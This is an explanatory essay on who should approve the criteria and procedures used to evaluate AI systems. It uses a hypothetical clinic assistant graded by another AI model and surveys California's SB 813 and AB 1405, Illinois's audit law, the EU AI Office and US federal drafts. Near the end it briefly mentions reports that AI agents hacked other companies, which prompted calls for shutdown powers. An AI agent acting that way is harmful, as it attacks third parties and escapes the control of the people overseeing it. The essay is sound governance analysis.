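# Who should oversee the criteria and processes used to evaluate AI systems

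## How an AI evaluation is built and who decides its parts

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system does. Companies evaluate their systems before releasing them, customers do so before buying, and governments increasingly ask for the results. A result such as "96% of answers acceptable" depends both on the system and on choices people made before the test began: what to look for, which cases to try, who grades the answers and what score is good enough. Someone has to approve those choices and check that the people running the test follow them.

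In a hypothetical example, a clinic has bought an AI assistant that sends 50,000 answers a week to patients' messages. A second AI model grades each answer against a written list of criteria, such as "tells the patient when to seek urgent care". The company that supplied the assistant also wrote the list, chose the second model and set the minimum acceptable score.

### The parts of an evaluation

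There is no agreed way to divide an evaluation into parts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists seven elements. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, lists three stages: choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and reporting. Six parts cover most of what matters for oversight.

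The purpose of an evaluation is the reason for running it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to settle the purpose first, because every later choice depends on it. One common purpose is to check a developer's claims. Another is to judge the system by criteria independent of those claims, a distinction that the US telecommunications agency NTIA draws in *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024). If the clinic's supplier has promised only polite answers within a minute, the assistant can meet those claims and still fail the second kind of test by telling a patient with chest pain to go back to bed.

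An evaluation criterion is a stated property on which the evaluator judges the system. Carro and colleagues warn against confusing it with a metric, the formula that turns judgements into a number. "Share of answers containing the words 'emergency department'" is a metric that is easy to compute, but an answer can contain those words while telling the patient not to go there. People who confuse the criterion with the metric can no longer ask whether the metric is any good.

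The test cases are the messages that the assistant answers. The grader is the person or AI model that decides whether each answer meets a criterion, and the pass mark is the score at which the system counts as acceptable. The report comes last and is the only part that most decision-makers see. The evaluation procedure is all the steps from picking the cases to writing the report, and the evaluator is whoever carries it out.

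### Same answers, different verdicts

Suppose the evaluator saves a random sample of 1,000 of the week's answers. The grader finds that 960 tell the patient when to seek urgent care. The pass mark is 95%, so the assistant passes with 96%. We can now change one part of the evaluation at a time while keeping the assistant and its saved answers the same.

| Part changed | New choice | Result | Verdict |
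|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether this version is at least as good as the last one, which scored 98% | 96% | Fail |
| Criterion | "Tells the patient which number to call or where to go" | 87% | Fail |
| Test cases | Only the 100 messages that describe possibly urgent symptoms | 70% | Fail |
| Grader | A stricter model that rejects a vague "seek help if it gets worse" | 91% | Fail |
| Pass mark | 97% | 96% | Fail |
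| Report | Separate figures for each type of message | 96% overall, 70% for urgent symptoms | Pass, with an obvious problem |

The other 900 test messages are about things like prescriptions and appointments, and in 890 of them a stock closing line about emergencies is enough to meet the criterion. The 96% therefore comes mostly from messages where the criterion hardly matters. If the sample is typical, about 5,000 messages a week describe possibly urgent symptoms, and around 1,500 of the replies to them leave out the advice.

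Real evaluations show such effects too. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) graded AI answers to 79 patient conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical test cases with criteria written by physicians. It used two Japanese versions of the criteria. One was a machine translation, and the other was drafted by AI and revised by Japanese physicians to fit local medicine. In one case, a model told a patient with chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. That answer scored 0.51 on the translated criteria and 0.84 on the adapted ones. The case came from Brazil, and the translated criterion for emergency numbers gave credit only for Brazilian ones. Of 54 answers to this patient (three each from 18 models), none met that criterion and 48 met the adapted version.

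This is the paper's showcase example, and the effect is usually smaller. Where the conversation was the same in both versions, verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the reworded criteria. Part of that is noise, since 7.3% of verdicts flipped even when the wording had not changed. The remaining differences tend to cancel out, so average scores over the whole benchmark moved by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ranking of the models largely held. The bad translation is therefore probably acceptable to someone who only wants to know which model is best, but not to a clinic that wants to know whether its patients get the right phone number.

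The choice of AI grader can change scores substantially. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes two AI graders that tracked human scores equally well but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays, so a pass mark of 700 could be much harder to reach under one than the other. Moving to a newer version of the same grader shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. The choice of grader also affected results in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, where a stricter AI grader marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models compared.

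### Why oversight moves away from single answers

Having people read all 50,000 answers each week, at two minutes per answer, would take about 1,667 hours, or the full-time work of some 42 people. A clinic that needs the assistant is unlikely to have that many staff to spare. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) consider expert review the best form of human evaluation but too slow and expensive to run continuously, so in practice experts mostly calibrate cheaper methods. The cheaper method here is the AI grader, whose own biases affect every verdict.

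This is a reason to focus people's limited time on the criteria and the procedure. A nurse who corrects one bad answer helps one patient, while correcting a badly worded criterion changes the grading of all 50,000 answers the following week. A mistake in that criterion also affects all of them.

Evaluators who look only at criteria will miss any failure that no criterion describes. For example, if a medical AI assistant gives correct answers that are so long that patients stop reading halfway, evaluators who check only a list of medical facts will not notice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading leads evaluators to measure properties that a machine can score easily rather than the ones they care about. Someone therefore still has to read raw answers, mainly to find out what the criteria leave out, because no one can catch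 every bad answer that way.

### Four things to oversee

An overseer, in the sense used from here on, is the body that approves the criteria or checks the evaluator's procedure. It does not grade ordinary answers itself. Oversight can have four different objects, and each calls for its own kind of question:

- Single outputs: did this answer tell this patient when to seek urgent care? A clinician can settle that by reading it.
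- The procedure: did the evaluator draw the cases as agreed, use the agreed grader and count the failures correctly? This takes access to records and some statistics.
- The criteria: are these the right properties, and is 95% enough? Medical knowledge helps, but how many missed warnings are tolerable is partly a moral question.
- The overseer itself: who appointed it, who pays it, and what happens if it approves a bad list?

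Checking one of these does not make up for neglecting another. In the chest-pain case, the grader found no Brazilian number and withheld the points, as the criterion required. An auditor who checked only whether the grader had followed the criteria would have found nothing wrong. Hisada and colleagues traced more than a third of the problems they corrected to the original HealthBench criteria rather than to translation. One of those criteria took away eight points for desirable first-aid instructions.

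People can take part in an evaluation without having a say over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to set the rules (what counts as harm, which metrics and automated graders to use, how to analyse the results) from contributing tasks, data or languages within rules that others have set. It examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. The published record shows no Kenyan role in running the models, though Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove Kenya was unable to run them. Similarly, if the clinic's nurses send the supplier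 typical messages to use as test cases, they contribute to the evaluation, but the supplier still decides what a good answer is.

### Self-assessment, customers and third parties

The usual terms for who does the assessing come from product standards. *Conformity assessment for standards writers*, guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes a first party (the maker or supplier), a second party (the user or purchaser) and a third party (an independent body). For the clinic's assistant, the first party would be the supplier, the second the clinic, and the third an outside organisation with no stake in either.

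AI researchers often use the same words differently. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), "second-party" means an evaluator working under contract, and "third-party" means an independent one. A testing firm hired by the supplier could therefore be called either, depending on who is describing it. The terms "self-assessment", "assessment by a customer" and "third-party audit" avoid this confusion, as long as "third-party audit" means an examination by an organisation that neither built nor uses the system and is not controlled by anyone who did or does.

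By design, standards do not specify which of these is appropriate. ISO's neutrality principle requires a standard to be written so that a supplier, a purchaser or an independent body could do the assessing, without stating a preference. A clinic that writes "tested to the standard" into its contract therefore still has to specify who does the testing.

### Who decides at present

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent count of official rules. It covers twenty jurisdictions where no developer of the most advanced models has its headquarters, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, which leaves out the United States and China. Five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills published up to 30 July 2026. They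 split each text into provisions, roughly one per section, and recorded who had to do what and with what legal force. An AI model did much of the first extraction. A researcher then checked every record against the original, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

The search found 136 provisions on evaluating AI or verifying claims about it, in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Only six are in binding law. Two of those set up institutions, and the other four require someone to carry out an evaluation. Of these four, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework law apply to companies that build models. (The paper's abstract mentions only the EU, but the detailed findings count both.) The other two concern the European Commission's own checks and the use of AI in Brazilian courts.

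Self-assessment is the most common arrangement. Ninety of the 136 provisions include it, while thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some provisions allow a choice. But Schwab and colleagues use the term broadly, to include organisations that test a system they have adopted, which ISO would call second-party assessment. Since 43 of the provisions apply to organisations that deploy AI and 40 to those that provide it, many of the ninety probably involve customers checking systems they bought rather than developers checking their own. The clinic's own tests would count as self-assessment by this definition. The clinic is still not independent, because it has paid for the assistant and cut its phone staff, and so has reasons to hope the assistant passes.

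Most of the provisions also name a type of test without specifying a benchmark, a pass mark or what counts as failure. The organisation that does the testing has to choose these, and they determine the result.

Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and caution against generalising from them. They coded what the texts require, which can differ from what people do. A Japanese interviewee told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", whatever its legal status. They also counted only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so the count would miss an older medical-device law that applied to the clinic's assistant. The finding that little is binding is therefore solid for this class of rules, but weaker as a description of everything a clinic must comply with.

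El Filali and Bedar describe a similar situation in the United States, which that sample did not include. NIST, the US standards institute, treats documented testing as a core activity but avoids specifying how much is enough, and its draft practices are voluntary. Even the EU's binding duty, which requires evaluation by "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", gives little detail about what those are. El Filali and Bedar think this shifts the job of defining evaluation onto the providers.

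Independent assessments of the most advanced systems do take place, but they are uneven. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes large differences in their scope, access, rigour and openness, and notes that companies often update a system without giving outsiders access to reassess it. An outside assessment of the clinic's assistant could therefore be sound but apply to a version that patients no longer use.

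## Choosing the body that oversees the criteria

Most of the rules that Schwab and colleagues counted let whoever runs a test decide what passing means. The main candidates to take over that decision are the company's board or internal auditors, an international standards organisation, a government agency or institute, a public panel of experts, and private evaluators designated by the state. They differ in expertise, access to confidential information, independence from people who want a pass, power to compel others, and speed.

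### Five candidates compared

A company's board and internal auditors know the product, can look at anything inside the company, and can act quickly, since a board can hold back a release without asking a court. But they work for the company. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of who audits what in nine high-risk industries, credits internal auditors with product-specific knowledge and direct access but notes that they serve private interests. The board of the clinic's supplier could order a better list of criteria tomorrow, but it would then have to explain to investors why the assistant scores 70%.

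International standards organisations have the broadest expertise. The California Chamber of Commerce, in a submission quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), praises them for bringing together thousands of specialists over many years. Taking that long is a problem for AI. A standard also has no force until a law or contract adopts it, and a committee writing for the whole world is unlikely to decide how many missed warnings one clinic should tolerate.

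A government agency can demand documents, order changes and impose fines if the law lets it. Stein and colleagues add that public bodies face public scrutiny and can hold security clearances, though their staffing and budgets are inflexible. A government institute without those legal powers is much weaker. In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes got access to companies' models through voluntary commitments, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), so a company could in principle have refused.

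A public expert panel can combine skills that no single office has, such as emergency medicine, statistics and the experience of being a patient. It usually only advises, and it sees confidential material only if someone grants access. Private evaluators can hire specialists quickly and take on many clients, but Stein and colleagues expect auditors to be lenient when the company they audit selects them, because they want to be selected again. State designation reduces this problem somewhat because an evaluator could lose that status.

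| Body | Expertise | Secret information | Independence | Legal power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board or internal audit | High on its own product | Full | Low | Only inside the company | High |
| Standards organisation | High and broad | Little | Medium, as industry takes part | None until a law or contract adopts the standard | Low |
| Government agency | Has to be built up | High if the law grants it | High towards companies, less towards politicians | High | Medium |
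| Public expert panel | High, but thin on each subject | Only what others grant | High if members have no ties | Usually advice only | Medium |
| Designated private evaluators | High in their specialty | By contract or law | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Little of their own | High |

These ratings are rough, and funding can change them. No candidate does well on everything, so the practical problem is how to divide the work among them.

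### The Oxford Martin criteria

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes four ways to divide the work: a government institute develops the evaluation itself, develops it with contractors, funds outsiders to develop it independently, or leaves the job to the AI company. The memo is about who should develop an evaluation rather than who should approve it, but developing one includes formulating the criteria, so most of its reasoning also applies to choosing who oversees them.

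The memo lists eight criteria for choosing among them, though it gives the total as nine. The first four concern the risk, and the other four concern the method of testing. The right-hand column below applies them to the clinic's criterion "tells the patient when to seek urgent care".

| Criterion | What it asks | The clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | How rare is knowledge of the danger? | Many doctors and nurses have it |
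| Sensitive information | Does the work need classified data or a security clearance? | No, though patients' messages are confidential |
| Urgency | Could harm come soon, with no adequate test available? | Yes, the assistant is already in use |
| Incentives | Does the test's developer want to prevent the harm as much as the public does? | The supplier and the clinic both have reasons to want a pass |
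| Access to the model | Are its answers enough, or must the developer see its inner workings? | Saved answers are enough |
| Cost | How much data, expert time and computing does the work take? | Mostly some clinicians' time |
| Expertise in the method | Does it take special skill to build the test? | Some, mainly to know how AI graders go wrong |
| Verifiability | Could a public body find out whether the test works? | Yes, a second group of doctors can regrade a sample |

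The criteria can conflict. Thurnherr and colleagues think an urgent evaluation should go to whoever can produce it fastest, which for the clinic is the supplier, but the supplier also has some of the worst incentives. The memo handles this in two steps. It first identifies which bodies are capable of the work. It then considers which of these would be quickest, which are independent enough given how bad the harm would be, and, if a capable body's interests differ from the public's, whether anyone would notice a bad test.

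In the clinic's case, doctors can read the criteria in an afternoon and would notice that they give credit for a stock closing line about emergencies. The supplier could therefore write the first draft this week, as long as clinicians with no stake in the sale can change it and make the final decision.

In the memo's examples, the choice of evaluator depends heavily on whether a test requires secret information and extensive access to the model. One test, in which the evaluators have such access, checks whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. Thurnherr and colleagues assign it to government institutes because it may require classified information. Another tests whether people get further towards such a weapon when the model supplies unclassified information. The potential harm is again very large, but the evaluator needs neither secrets nor extensive access,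 so the memo recommends that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to develop tests that others can verify. It recommends the same for tests of cyber misuse that use only a model's outputs.

The memo does not weight its criteria, so two careful people could sort the same evaluation differently. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the memo is not a detailed algorithm and that the answers will change as risks and methods change. It is probably most useful as a checklist that requires decision-makers to give reasons for their choice.

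One of its suggestions is that a public body could negotiate access to the models on behalf of outside evaluators. Evaluators who depend on contracts from AI companies have a conflict of interest too, though a milder one than the companies have. This arrangement would make them less dependent on the companies and let the public body see the terms of access.

### Public bodies for the critical tests, private auditors for the rest

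Stein and colleagues reach a similar division by studying audits in other industries. Their nine cases include audits of aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, companies' annual reports, radio devices and medical software. They split each audit into three stages (developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence) and recorded whether public or private bodies carried out each stage. They also asked who checks the auditors.

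They then scored each industry on what they call criticality, which combines how much harm outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, which are numerous and not very dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the public body judges only the auditors.

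Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings or to information relevant to national security. A team might combine officials, government-appointed experts and senior people from the AI company. Private auditors under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security and run the tests that need only a model's answers. A large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for its share of this work.

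Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their study shows how governments divide auditing but doesn't measure whether the audits prevent harm. They assume that an auditing regime works well when the type of auditor suits the industry's conditions. This is plausible, but nine cases can't establish it. A government might also leave radio devices to private auditors to save money. The study therefore supports the recommendation better as a description of normal practice than as advice on what works.

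The study leaves out audits of finished AI products, so applying it to the clinic's assistant is a stretch, but a modest one because its cases include medical software. A missed warning can kill a patient, but the evidence is cheap to collect and involves no state secrets. If thousands of clinics buy such assistants, no agency could test them all. These considerations point towards private auditors.

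Stein and colleagues accept auditors selected by the audited company only where the risks are well understood and the testing procedure is standardised. Neither is true yet of AI that answers patients, so by their standard the supplier shouldn't choose its own auditor. It would be sensible for a public health authority to approve the criteria with advice from clinicians and patients, appoint a private auditor to check the procedure, and keep the power to suspend the assistant. A public body with security clearances, rather than the clinic, should assess whether the underlying general-purpose model could help someone make a pathogen.

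### How SB 813 approves private evaluators

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets rules for private evaluators designated by the state. Under the bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency, part of the state administration, may designate an AI auditor as an "independent verification organization" if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so.

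The law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for withdrawing it. Newsom moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027 in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued nine days after the law was signed. The first designations can come only after these rules are written.

An applicant has to submit its qualifications, evidence that it meets the agency's criteria, and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The state therefore approves a verifier that brings its own way of measuring. Suppose two organisations apply to examine medical assistants. One would count the answers that mention emergency care anywhere, and the other would have doctors read the answers to the 100 urgent messages. The clinic's assistant would get about 96% from the first and 70% from the second.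 The agency could reject the first applicant as incompetent, but the law doesn't require it to make the two agree on a criterion or a pass mark.

Working groups advise the agency on identifying standards and on writing its procedures and criteria. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must report their findings to the legislature. The agency consults a longer list of people, including consumer, labour and civil-society groups, "as appropriate", so patients, for example, have no guaranteed seat.

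The rules on money are fairly permissive. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The verifier must also be independent of the company in its operations and management. These rules prohibit a bonus for a pass, but the verifier still has a financial interest in being hired again the next year.

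The agency's procedures for suspending or terminating a designation have to consider six things:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentation in an application, audit report or disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

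Each verifier reports once a year to the agency and the legislature, starting at least a year after its designation. The report summarises the verifier's standards and methods and describes any changes to its governance, its funding or the information in its application. The verifier may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders can therefore learn that something was removed, and an investigator can probably still obtain it later.

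SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit before developing or operating an AI system in California. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, however, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive.

### How the planned commission disappeared

SB 813 originally would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models as safe (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. This presumption would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

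Later versions dropped that presumption and created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. By June 2026 the commission was to have seven members. The governor would appoint five: an academic and one representative each from a larger AI business, a smaller AI business, civil society and workers. The Attorney General and the president of the state's accountancy board, or their deputies, would fill the other two seats.

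This commission would have written standards itself, including a "minimum compliance standard" to establish whether a system met state law and an "advanced safety standard" to identify systems that went well beyond it. The commission would have reviewed both at least once a year. Companies could still have ignored the advanced standard, but people could have judged a verifier's methods against a public text written by a public body.

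Encode, an advocacy group that offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, didn't want the governor to appoint the whole commission, and the bill's author agreed to give each house of the legislature one appointment. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and everything else. It also asked whether the standards would go through the normal rule-making process, with public comment and court review. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded to both points by suggesting that working groups handle individual standards and that the final standards be adopted through the normal process.

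That might have worked, because seven people can oversee criteria for many fields if specialists do the drafting, much as a hospital board oversees surgical protocols it doesn't write. But amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the state-written standards and the commission that would have turned the working groups' advice into them, keeping only the working groups. The Senate accepted the changed bill six days later, 37 to 0.

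### The objections to SB 813 and the case for it

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association for software companies, welcomed these cuts in a letter the next day but still opposed the bill for five reasons.

The association's first objection is that it's premature to designate verifiers, because California has no general duty to audit private companies' AI and hasn't decided which uses need outside verification. Its second is that the bill sets few minimum qualifications: an applicant doesn't need a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised scheme or independent validation of its methods. Third, the association would rather build on international standards, and it points to a joint committee of ISO and its sister organisation IEC that has published more than 20 AI standards.

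The fourth objection concerns lawsuits. Audits that follow an "identified" standard count in court, but the bill doesn't establish who identifies a standard or how. Companies may feel pressure to buy audits defensively, so the audits would be less voluntary than they look. Finally, the association prefers risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which companies already use.

State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and the organisation Fathom sponsored it. McNerney argued that standards should come from independent experts and academics who can adapt them as the technology changes. The Omidyar Network, which supported the bill, said the state would set the outcomes it wants, such as safety and privacy, and qualified experts would verify that systems achieve them. Earlier California bills had repeatedly tried and failed to make audits compulsory. The Assembly committee thought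 the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors honest.

The supporters have the better argument on timing. If the state waits for compulsory audits before designating verifiers, and waits for competent verifiers before making audits compulsory, it will get neither. The objections about qualifications and "identified" standards are much stronger, and anyone copying the law should fix both problems. But these objections are hard to reconcile with the association's relief at the end of the commission, which would have written the missing standards. The association says international organisations should write them, but that takes time. It also prefers tools that companies apply to themselves, which would not change who chooses the criteria.

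The August amendments also weakened the supporters' case. Much of what they wrote in favour of the bill assumed that the state would set the outcomes, but the law as signed creates only the verifiers. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares verifiers to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on each report, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The comparison leaves out that accounting firms don't decide what counts as profit. Because accounting standards are set elsewhere, an outsider can tell when an auditor has broken them, but it is harder to catch a bad verifier that supplied its own benchmarks.

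The industry wasn't united, either. OpenAI is on the association's list of members, but Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the company supported SB 813 and its companion bill.

### Registered auditors and compulsory audits

The companion bill, AB 1405, became law on the same day and covers a wider group than the designated verifiers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. The law also contains conflict-of-interest rules, which accountants can satisfy through their existing licence.

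Newsom's September order also sped this up, setting a deadline of 1 December 2027 for what is apparently the registry. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

Registration under AB 1405 makes it possible to identify and exclude a bad auditor, but it doesn't establish whether "mentions the emergency department" is a good criterion. If the clinic were in California and hired a registered auditor, it would know whom to complain about but would still have to ask where the list of criteria came from.

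Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in early July 2026, requires developers that make the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can pursue penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

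Under the bill the legislature sent to the governor, auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need. Their report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, the audit method and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The Attorney General and the state's emergency-management agency may read the full report, and the developer publishes a summary.

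This bill is considerably stronger than SB 813 on access and enforcement, but not much different on criteria. The developer writes its own safety framework, covering how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then has to follow it. An auditor can catch a developer that ignores its framework, but is much less likely to fault one that faithfully follows a lax framework. The bill requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but around the same time, business groups in California, including the Chamber of Commerce, described the whole field of AI auditing as virtually non-existent.

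Virginia is further behind. It has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license independent AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

In November 2026, California's government returned to the question that the August amendments had left open. In September, after reports that AI agents had hacked other companies, Newsom had ordered the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts on stronger rules. The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), propose that the state rather than the companies set baseline standards for every AI company. They would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency when companies refuse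 to contain a system that goes wrong, according to Johnson (2026) in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

These proposals are not binding. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation. A bill would have to settle which agency writes the standards and who advises it, so the argument about seven commissioners may well start again.

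### The European Union: one enforcer and two advisers

The EU gave these roles to separate bodies under its AI Act. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It can request documents and access to a model, including its source code, evaluate the model itself, and appoint independent experts to help. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

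The Commission selects a Scientific Panel of independent experts to advise the office. The panel's main independent power is to issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert can lead the office to evaluate the model, but the panel can't order a company to do anything. The Advisory Forum represents stakeholders, including industry, small companies, civil society and academia. It gives advice and has no enforcement powers.

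This design is better for oversight than California's present one. People with technical knowledge can raise an alarm without the consent of the company or the enforcer, and the enforcer can act on it. A company that disagrees with the panel can also argue its case to a public authority. The design's weakness is that the Act largely leaves the criteria to the providers.

Staffing is another concern. When the European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 employees across all the office's tasks, including model evaluation. Stein and colleagues thought a jurisdiction the size of the EU might need hundreds for auditing alone.

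The enforcement powers are so new that there is little activity to judge. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. If they are right, the office could have strong powers over models on the market but few over how they are tested beforehand.

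### What Washington has proposed

The US federal government has no equivalent. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for outside assessment but does not define who qualifies to provide it. A specialist laboratory might count, and so might a consultancy that has never tested a model. The word "outside" also does not exclude an evaluator that the company picks, pays and can replace if it dislikes the result.

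Congress has considered stricter arrangements. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organisations, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, receive their findings and discipline them. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted material. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety framework was adequate as well as whether the developer followed it, which would remove the main weakness of the Illinois audits. The Center would also write standards for evaluating AI systems, but these would be voluntary.

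*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so whoever grants approval would in effect decide the pass mark. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. None is law, and none would override stronger state rules, so the duties in Illinois and any standards California adopts would still apply.

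## Choosing the members: experts and the people affected

The body that approves the criteria for the clinic's assistant could include emergency doctors, the nurses who used to answer the messages, a statistician and patients. They know different things, but some of the questions they'll face can't be settled by more knowledge.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether this test measures missed emergencies is a question of fact. It measures them badly, because an answer could meet the clinic's criterion just by including a stock closing line. A doctor and a statistician can show this by rereading the answers to the 100 urgent messages.

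How many missed emergencies are tolerable is a question of value. Suppose a pass mark of 90% on urgent messages would force the supplier to make the assistant more cautious. Missed emergencies would fall from about 1,500 a week to 500, but another 2,000 patients a week would go to an emergency department unnecessarily. Doctors can estimate both numbers, and also how often a missed emergency ends in death, but they aren't trained to judge how many unnecessary visits are worth one avoided death. A patient who lives next to the hospital and one who lives two hours away may reasonably disagree about that.

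Many criteria mix questions of fact with value judgements. Whether an assistant's advice to "seek help if it gets worse" is clear enough depends partly on what patients do after reading it and partly on the value judgement of how far the assistant should err towards alarm. Patients also know some of the facts better than doctors do, such as what people without a car do when a message tells them to go to hospital at night. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public input exercises on AI, similarly says in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* that users are the first to notice when a model fits a culture or region badly.

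Experts and staff can make value judgements without noticing. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) describes how an organisation chose criteria for language models for government use in Dutch. Its advisory board members came from within the organisation and included AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. They rated ten possible dimensions from 1 to 5 and discussed the results. They agreed that a model may fail to answer as long as it is honest about its limits. That's sensible for an official who can look the answer up elsewhere, but a patient with chest pain at midnight might prefer an uncertain answer to none.

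### Experts or the public?

The case for expert control is that people who can't test a criterion can't tell whether it is a good one. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, complains that Europe's many expert groups on AI have consisted of generalists, with mixed results. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), he wants people who have themselves uncovered the abilities and risks of advanced models. Experts can also act faster and handle information that would be dangerous to share widely.

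The case for democratic control is mostly about fairness. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) start from the view that developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide how a language model behaves. They draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure. If an expert committee sets the tolerable number of missed warnings, a patient who would have chosen a lower number has no comparable reason to accept the decision.

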